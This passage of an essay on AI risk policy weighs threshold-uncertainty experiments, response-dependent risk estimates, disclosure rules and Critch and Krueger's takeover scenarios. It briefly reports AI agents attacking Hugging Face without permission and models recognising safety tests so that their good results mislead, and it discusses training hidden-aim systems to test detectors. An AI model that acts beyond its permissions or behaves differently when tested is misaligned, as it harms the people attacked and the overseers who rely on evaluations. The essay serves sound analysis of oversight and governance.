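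*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes several proposals to shift the burden of proof to developers, because they know more about their models than regulators do. One would require a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its system meets the regulator's standards. But developers don't know enough either. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. If regulators demanded such assurances, they would in effect ban the most capable models, and the companies and their customers would bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should decide on one openly rather than create it by accident through its choice of a standard of proof.

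### An unknown threshold

Uncertainty can also destroy cooperation between people who all want to avoid a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from a laboratory game about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips of their own, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions. In the versions with unknown values, a spinning wheel determined them after the students had bought their chips.

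| Chips needed | Loss if the group failed | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous, but uncertainty about the damage did no harm. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and the other nine members buy 15 each. The tenth can complete the total by buying 15 chips for €6, and earns back €0.75 on them. Buying none would save her €5.25 but lose her €15, so she buys them. She would do the same without knowing the exact loss, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than she would save.

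Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and every member has bought all ten cheap chips, so that the group has 100. One more chip would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the usual €0.05, that makes €0.20, but the chip costs €1. The group would gain €2 from it, yet no member gains by buying it. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns what would be an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett concludes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries can see the threshold and have a great deal to gain by avoiding it, the danger is enough to enforce their agreement.

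The students who didn't know the threshold also pledged more chips but bought fewer. When only the threshold was unknown, students proposed an average total of 166 chips, compared with 152 among those who knew both values. Their pledges added up to about 158 chips, but they bought only 77. In that version, 82% of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

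Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a sharp dividing line between threshold ranges narrow enough for people to avoid catastrophe and ranges that are too wide. We can estimate roughly where the line falls by comparing what a chip is worth to its buyer with the €1 it costs. If the range is 20 chips wide, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by five points and is worth €0.80, which is less than its price. If the range is 10 wide, a chip is worth €1.55. The results fit this well. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that no group avoided catastrophe when the range was 140 to 160, but 40% did when it was 145 to 155.

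Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning could help groups that started without knowing how much money they needed. Groups of six paid into a fund over ten rounds, knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received a narrower range. The table shows how many groups paid in at least $120, the average threshold.

| What groups learned halfway through | Groups that reached $120 |
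|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| The threshold is between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| The threshold is between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player $22 of their $40.

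None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to it is an inference. The damage in the game would correspond to how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and the threshold to the level of AI ability at which people could no longer regain control. If the comparison holds, companies could disagree about how bad the outcome would be and still hold back, as long as they all knew which model would cross the threshold. They don't know that, and they are more uncertain than the students, who at least knew that the threshold was equally likely to be any number between 100 and 200. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation in a similar game suffered especially badly when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was.

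The comparison is imperfect because the students needed to reach a total together, while a single AI company could cross a dangerous threshold alone. But not knowing where the threshold is can lead even one company into disaster. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps in ability. Each step earns the company 5, and crossing the threshold loses it 100. The first step has a 1% chance of crossing, so its expected loss is 1, and the company gains on average by taking it. The chance rises with each safe step, and the company would keep going until the next step had a 5% chance of crossing, which happens when 20 steps are left. A company that follows this plan has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold before it stops. If it knew where the threshold was, it would stop one step short.

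People may also be able to cooperate without knowing the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that groups with an uncertain threshold still do better than groups with none, so vague warnings about AI may be better than no warnings. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that don't rely on fear of the catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so even governments that were unsure about the ozone layer knew they would lose trade by not joining. An AI treaty could perhaps restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members, although it would still need inspectors to find out who was breaking the rules.

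### Estimates that include the response

Suppose two analysts both think there is a 40% chance that somebody will build dangerous misaligned systems this century. One thinks there is a 95% chance that companies and governments will respond adequately, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. Their estimates of the risk are

40% × (1 − 95%) = 2%

40% × (1 − 50%) = 20%

These analysts agree about the technology, and their totals differ tenfold only because they disagree about institutions. Someone who saw only the totals might try to settle the disagreement with research on alignment. If that research persuaded both analysts to halve the 40%, their totals would be 1% and 10%, still ten times apart. Real estimates also include forecasts about how institutions will respond. Three of FRI's concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 because of how governments and the public had reacted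 to AI that spring.

If the risk depends on the response, publishing an estimate can change the risk. Suppose governments read the 2% estimate and relax, so that the chance of an adequate response falls to 80%. The risk is then 8%. If they instead read the 20% estimate and are alarmed, so that the chance of an adequate response rises to 90%, the risk is 4%. Both estimates are wrong, and the reassuring one leads to a higher risk. If the chance of an adequate response rises steadily as the published estimate goes from 2% to 20%, the only estimate that would still be right after publication is about 7%.

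*Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same effect in elections, where a forecast of victory can make a candidate's supporters complacent and mobilise the other side. If the favourite then loses, people may blame the forecaster, although the forecast may have been accurate until people read it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. *Save 2050* (2026), which proposes a worldwide forecasting system, warns that people who believe a bleak prediction may give up and so help to bring it about.

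*Save 2050* suggests making predictions conditional, for example by saying what will happen if nobody acts. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which sets out a method for analysing risks from the most capable AI systems, similarly builds its scenarios first without countermeasures and then with them. Predicting this way would have shown the two analysts that they agreed on the 40%.

For AI, though, it isn't clear what "if nobody acts" means. Companies already train their models to be controllable. One analyst might count this training as part of the response and the other as part of the technology. Their two figures of 40% would then refer to different things, and the agreement would be a coincidence. Forecasters could avoid this by giving one figure for a world in which companies keep their present safety practices and another for a world with a specific new law.

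### Warnings that people heed

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, they also remove the evidence that the warning was right. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) explains that if people stay at home during an outbreak and few fall ill, staying at home can look unnecessary. People who feel that they are acting together may see the low number of cases as a shared success, while people who have split into hostile groups more readily conclude that somebody exaggerated the threat. People who argue about AI are already divided, so they may well conclude the same about an AI warning that worked.

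Suppose the public thinks a group of experts is equally likely to be right or wrong about AI. If the experts are right, each danger they warn about has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if people ignore the warning and a 2% chance if people act on it. If the experts are wrong, there will be no disasters either way. The experts give five warnings, people act on all of them, and no disaster occurs.

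| How the public interprets the five quiet outcomes | Chance that the experts are right |
|---|---|
| It remembers that people acted | 47% |
| It forgets that people acted | 25% |

If experts warn of a disaster and it doesn't happen after precautions are taken, the public should hardly change its opinion of them, because the precautions may have prevented it. But if the public forgets the precautions, it will lose much of its trust in those experts. For example, if Anthropic prevents an accident by delaying its next model, people will be able to see the losses caused by the delay but not the accident it prevented.

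Alarmists can use this argument too. The 47% also means that, if people acted each time, five false alarms would barely discredit the experts who were wrong. Acting on all five would be expensive. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) models how communities respond to flood warnings and finds that issuing them too readily increases losses when forecasts are inaccurate and precautions are costly. Both conditions probably hold for AI.

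Ignored warnings are much more informative than heeded ones. OpenAI had several signs of trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack showed that the signs were worth taking seriously. Nobody should ignore a warning about extinction to see whether it was right, but developers can sometimes make a safer comparison by running the same test with and without a precaution. OpenAI later made such a comparison by testing with its products' instructions and software. This only works for dangers that a laboratory can contain.

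### Rules that produce evidence

Companies keep some of what they know secret and move faster than outsiders can study them. Anthropic released new models in the same month that METR published its second review of the August risk report. Opponents of rules that would require disclosure or slow companies down then cite the resulting lack of evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

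A company with no duty to keep records may not create the evidence it could later disclose. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault can help convince a jury that the company is liable. Employees who follow such advice will put less in writing, and regulators who later request records will find less.

Casper and colleagues propose escaping this circle by distinguishing two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutritional labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, since the ban might be a mistake, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels provide evidence.

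They list fifteen objectives of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and would keep a register of the most capable models. Developers would have to document:

- how each model should behave, and basic facts such as its scale
- their own risk assessments and those of independent assessors
- plans to reduce the risks, and the model's effects after release
- their security, use of computing power and procedures for shutting a model down

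The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its rivals. The remaining objectives are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require reports of serious incidents. A government can adopt all of these measures without first deciding whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 20%.

Bommasani and colleagues reach similar conclusions in the California report, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their safety practices and tests, and outsiders can check it. They also want legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They argue that publication alone isn't enough because companies can mislead the public about what they know. For example, ExxonMobil's researchers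 modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

Rishi Bommasani was also first author on the article that Casper and colleagues criticised for demanding strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI policies. Evidently, people can agree on rules that produce evidence even when they disagree about how much evidence a ban would need.

They may still disagree about what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies. They correctly note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode, but that prediction rests on well-tested physics. Simulations of a loss of control deserve much less confidence because they have no comparable theory behind them.

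Some of the fifteen objectives are now law, including the incident reports that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require. By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one at the federal level. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio and colleagues' report, the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Bengio and colleagues think such laws may give policymakers more relevant information, but say it is too early to know how useful they will be.

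Casper and colleagues consider the downsides of rules like registration practically negligible, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This seems too optimistic for the full list of rules. Outside risk assessments are expensive, and harder for a small company to afford than for OpenAI. Published details can help attackers or rivals, even after redaction. A duty to report dangers may also discourage companies from looking for them, unless the law specifies which tests they must run. And if models recognise those tests, the government may receive many reassuring reports that are poor evidence of safety.

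Companies also worry that the information will lead to tougher rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their reply is mostly right, although policymakers can also overreact to a frightening report.

A more serious problem for anyone worried about the next few years is that reporting rules don't slow AI development, and a government may treat them as a substitute for rules that would. Reports also go out of date. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish grows about tenfold in a year, so an annual report could describe systems far less capable than the ones in use when the next report is due. A law requiring a new report whenever a model passed a certain level of ability would be more useful than one requiring a report every year.

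## What would remain if either kind of obstacle were removed

Technical and non-technical obstacles reinforce each other, so it is hard to tell from events alone which matters more. Two thought experiments can separate them. In one, everyone knows how large the risk is, but companies and governments behave as they do now. In the other, everyone cooperates, but nobody can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one.

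### If everyone knew the risk

Suppose everyone knew the true probability that AI development, at its present pace and with present safety practices, would cause an existential catastrophe, and knew how it would happen. Governments could then cite that probability to justify a policy, and nobody could object that the probability was speculative.

Much would depend on how much time and money prevention would take. If the danger came from one kind of reward used in training, and developers could replace that reward in a week, they would probably do so whether the risk was 1% or 50%. Competition between developers would matter if the only remedy were to slow down.

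The game between two laboratories, A and B, shows what might happen then. As before, winning the market alone is worth 10, sharing it safely is worth 6 and losing it is worth 0. Each laboratory that races adds an independent risk of disaster. Now A counts a disaster as −90, while B counts it as −10. The table gives each laboratory's best choice, which is the same whatever the other does.

| Risk added by each laboratory that races | A | B | Risk that remains |
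|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Races | Races | 2% |
| 10% | Slows down | Races | 10% |
| 50% | Slows down | Slows down | 0% |

The middle case, a 10% chance of disaster, is the most dangerous. The careful laboratory stops but the gambler carries on alone, so better evidence no longer helps and only a binding rule would. At 50%, even the gambler stops without any law. The more laboratories there are, the more likely it is that one of them is a gambler. The exact figures depend on the payoffs. For example, a company that thought a disaster no worse than losing the market would race even at 30%.

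Governments that agreed on the risk could still disagree about what to do. Suppose again that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, equal to 0.25% of the people alive. A delay that removed the whole risk would save more people alive today than it would let die if it lasted less than four years at a risk of 1%, or less than 40 years at 10%. So at 1%, a government that counts only people alive today might reject a five-year delay, while one that also counts future generations might accept it. At 10% or 50%, both should accept it. But they might still be too late if the catastrophe was three years away and a treaty took four years.

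Climate change is a useful but imperfect historical comparison. In its first assessment, in 1990, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) expected scientists to need at least another decade to detect the human contribution unequivocally. By 2007 it called the warming itself unequivocal and blamed people for most of it with over 90% confidence. But emissions kept rising. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, shows that fossil fuels produced about 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000 and more than 33 billion in 2010. The projection for 2026 is 38.2 billion.

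Most of the temporary falls in emissions came from economic disruption. Emissions dropped by 3.3% when the Soviet Union dissolved, by 1.5% in the global financial crisis and by 5.7% in the COVID-19 pandemic. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists five years between 1974 and 2009 when emissions fell slightly before rising again. This year's projected fall of 0.4% is partly due to the war in Iran, and a climate scientist quoted in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) expects emissions to rebound when the oil market recovers.

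Knowledge was of some use, however. According to CSIRO, total emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty economies have significantly cut their fossil emissions while growing. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising demand would otherwise cause. People seem to have acted on their knowledge mostly where they had an affordable alternative, and even then it took decades.

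AI should be easier to restrain than fossil fuels in some ways. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, while almost every household and business uses fossil fuels. The heads of AI companies would also die in an extinction, whereas much of the damage from warming falls on other people and later generations. But a country that restrains its AI development may fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, which isn't usually a concern for a country that burns less coal. A response that took 36 years would also be far too slow for AI.

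### If everyone cooperated

Suppose every developer and government shared what it knew and kept to common decisions, so that nobody raced and evaluators saw everything. They still couldn't tell whether a more capable system would be safe, so they would stop at the present level of ability and keep using existing models. They would then have to decide how long to wait.

Another year of waiting is worthwhile if

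chance of finding a reliable test that year × reduction in risk from having the test > cost of a year's delay

As before, a year's delay is assumed to be as bad as 0.25 percentage points of added risk. If a test would cut the risk of going ahead from 10% to 1%, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding the test each year is above 0.25 ÷ 9, or about 2.8%.

Researchers don't know that chance either, and each year of failure should lower their estimate of it. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a test is possible. If it is, they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, and it would remove nine-tenths of the risk.

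| Risk of going ahead without a test | Longest worthwhile wait | Chance of finding the test in that time | Deaths from the delay if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | – | None |
| 10% | 10 years | 33% | 200 million |
| 50% | 27 years | 47% | 540 million |

Nobody would know which row was correct. Someone who thought all three rows equally likely should use their average of about 20%, which would justify waiting up to 18 years. The wait could be longer if existing models provided many of the benefits of advanced AI in the meantime.

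The rule also implies that, after ten years without success, people should proceed despite a 10% chance of catastrophe. Many would find this appalling, and anyone who cares enough about future generations should reject it. So people who cooperated would still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they could argue about this without worrying that a rival would decide for them.

The finding that ends the wait would have to be more than a run of good test results. Researchers could deliberately train some systems to have hidden harmful aims, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask another team to pick them out. If the team found all of 29 hidden cases, they could be 95% sure that their method missed fewer than one in ten systems of that kind. Suppose a tenth of new systems are dangerous, and the method catches 90% of those but also raises a false alarm about 5% of the safe ones. The chance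 that a system it clears is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2%

That would be close to the tenfold reduction assumed in the calculations above. But systems that researchers make dangerous on purpose may be easier to recognise than ones that become dangerous by accident, and all of them would be less capable than the systems people were waiting to build. So developers would also need a good explanation of why the method would keep working. Finding a way to contain a system safely, whatever its aims, could also end the wait.

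The history of the ozone layer gives some reason to hope that governments can cooperate under uncertainty. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), scientists discovered in 1973 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists did not confirm that chlorine from these gases was causing the hole until the months after that agreement. In 1990, governments agreed to phase the gases out entirely.

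Governments limited CFCs without complete knowledge, but they had the kind of knowledge this thought experiment removes. Chemists could tell a CFC from a harmless gas and measure how much of it was in the air. Governments could start with a partial cut and make deeper ones later, because a few more years of CFCs would not end humanity. The few companies that made the gases could sell substitutes. AI also has few leading producers, and they could keep selling their present models, but these are a poor substitute for what investors hope advanced AI will do. A partial limit on AI might also miss the one dangerous system.

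The first ozone and climate agreements both came before the science was complete, but they had very different results. The cost of acting and the number of people who had to change their behaviour seem to explain the difference better than the quality of the evidence does. Two cases are too few to confirm this, and neither shows what governments would do if they couldn't identify what they wanted to restrict.

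### Which obstacle matters more?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI puts more weight on the technical obstacles. Stefan Schubert, a critic, pointed out that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons for expecting ruin concerned AI systems and only one concerned society's response. Bensinger answered that the argument needs strong claims only about two problems: aligning very powerful AI, and deploying it so that it stops anyone else's AI from destroying the world. He thinks weak claims about society are enough, for example that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AI, at least one would. A panic might lead to bans that delay superintelligence by 5 years, or even 20, but he would still expect catastrophe if it arrived in 2055 instead of 2035.

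Schubert objected that if the outcome depends on society's response, and nobody knows what that will be, nobody should be so sure of ruin. Bensinger agrees that the response is uncertain, and says this is one of his main reasons for hope. But he thinks we can be fairly confident that people won't manage something extremely hard, even if we can't predict what they will do. This is reasonable, since you can be confident that a stranger won't run a marathon in two and a half hours even if you know nothing else about her. But the argument only works if the task really is that hard, so it depends on how difficult alignment is.

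A better objection is that Bensinger's claims about society are stronger than they look. If each of fifty companies has an independent 5% chance of using dangerous AI, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If a treaty left only three such companies, it would be 14%. Laws and supply chains help determine the number of such companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views are close to Bensinger's, once thought that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would buy much time. He later lowered his estimate somewhat, towards the scale of the First World War, because production of advanced AI chips depends on lithography machines from a single manufacturer, ASML. Either effort would be enormous, but his revision shows that the difficulty of the deployment problem depends partly on how an industry is organised.

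Critch and Krueger, both AI researchers, worry about what happens after somebody works out how to make one system do what one person wants. Other people would then want a share of control, the creators would want to sell copies, and rivals would try to build their own. The world would soon contain many powerful systems working for many people. Critch and Krueger doubt that safety research on one system and one user would be enough to prevent a catastrophe then.

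Critch and Krueger give the example of a company whose system lacks one ability it would need to become unstoppable. Another group then publishes an algorithm from which the system learns that ability. Neither group built the dangerous system alone. Some members of each might have seen the danger, but each group had its own reasons to continue, much as countries have their own reasons to keep emitting carbon. Those reasons are a non-technical obstacle, while the difficulty of predicting the effects that many systems will have on one another is a technical one. Critch and Krueger want technical research on both problems, including ways for people with different interests to oversee a system together.

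The best objection, which Critch and Krueger state themselves, is that once people have reliable AI systems, they may be able to agree on how to use them by ordinary means. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy runs the basic protocols of the internet. The internet is a weak precedent because a computer that ignores the common standard can't communicate with the others, so hardly anyone gains by breaking it. The Montreal Protocol is a stronger one. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether people would reach agreement on AI, and they recommend preparing for failure, which seems sensible because carbon emissions are a counterexample.

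Narayanan and Kapoor also think institutions will decide the outcome, but they are much more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. AI may spread slowly too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it couldn't overcome them by improving its own design.

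Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control a system without being sure of its aims. They can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access and build in automatic cut-offs. They also argue that regulators can end a race by making companies face consequences for their accidents. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. If they are right about control, the cooperating developers in the second thought experiment might not have to wait long.

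AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool that failed in hospitals, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The most important early users are AI companies, which face little regulation and can use each model to help build the next.

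The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the harm came during development, before the slow process of adoption had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have prevented the attack, which is probably true, but OpenAI had the expertise and failed to use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system that acts without permission must be able to do the same.

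That later essay also shows how much their optimism depends on governments. Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would work for a few months at most, because rivals and openly available models catch up. They prefer resilience, meaning stronger defences across society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the computer security of hospitals and power grids. But they admit that this requires legislators and many agencies to work together, and that the US government is bad at it. Restricting a few companies is easier because a president can often do it alone. If governments don't improve, slow diffusion may give people time that they fail to use.

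### What could reduce each obstacle

The table lists the main obstacles, with the technical ones first. The times are rough guesses and assume that the people named start now.

| Obstacle | What it blocks | What would reduce it | Who could do it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems outgrow the tests | Forecasts of when danger could arrive | Longer and more realistic tasks | METR and other evaluators | Months, then again for later models |
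| No past cases | A reliable base rate | Separate statements of the evidence for and against catastrophe | Forecasters and the officials who consult them | Now, but the cases will still be missing |
| Arguments with many steps | Agreement on the total risk | Research on individual premises | Researchers and their funders | One to three years for the early premises |
| Models recognise tests | Trust in good results | Tests that resemble real use; ways of reading a model's aims | Safety researchers with access to the models | Unknown |
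| No proven method of alignment | Safe development of very capable systems | Alignment research; ways to contain a misaligned system | AI companies, universities and government institutes | Unknown |
| Many systems affect one another | Safety when each system works as intended | Trials with many systems; automatic cut-offs | AI companies and regulators | Several years |
| Secrecy | Outside checks on companies' claims | Embedded evaluators; disclosure laws | AI companies; legislators | Months by agreement, one to three years by law |
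| Interests and group loyalty | Fair judgement of the evidence | Independent funding; joint studies by opponents | Funders and universities | One to two years |
| Competition between companies | Slowing down | Binding limits with penalties | National legislatures | Two years or more |
| Rivalry between countries | A worldwide limit | Inspections; controls on advanced chips | The United States, China and countries that supply chipmaking equipment | Several years |
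| Slow institutions | A response in time | Rules that take effect at set levels of ability; stronger public defences | Legislatures and government agencies | One to three years |
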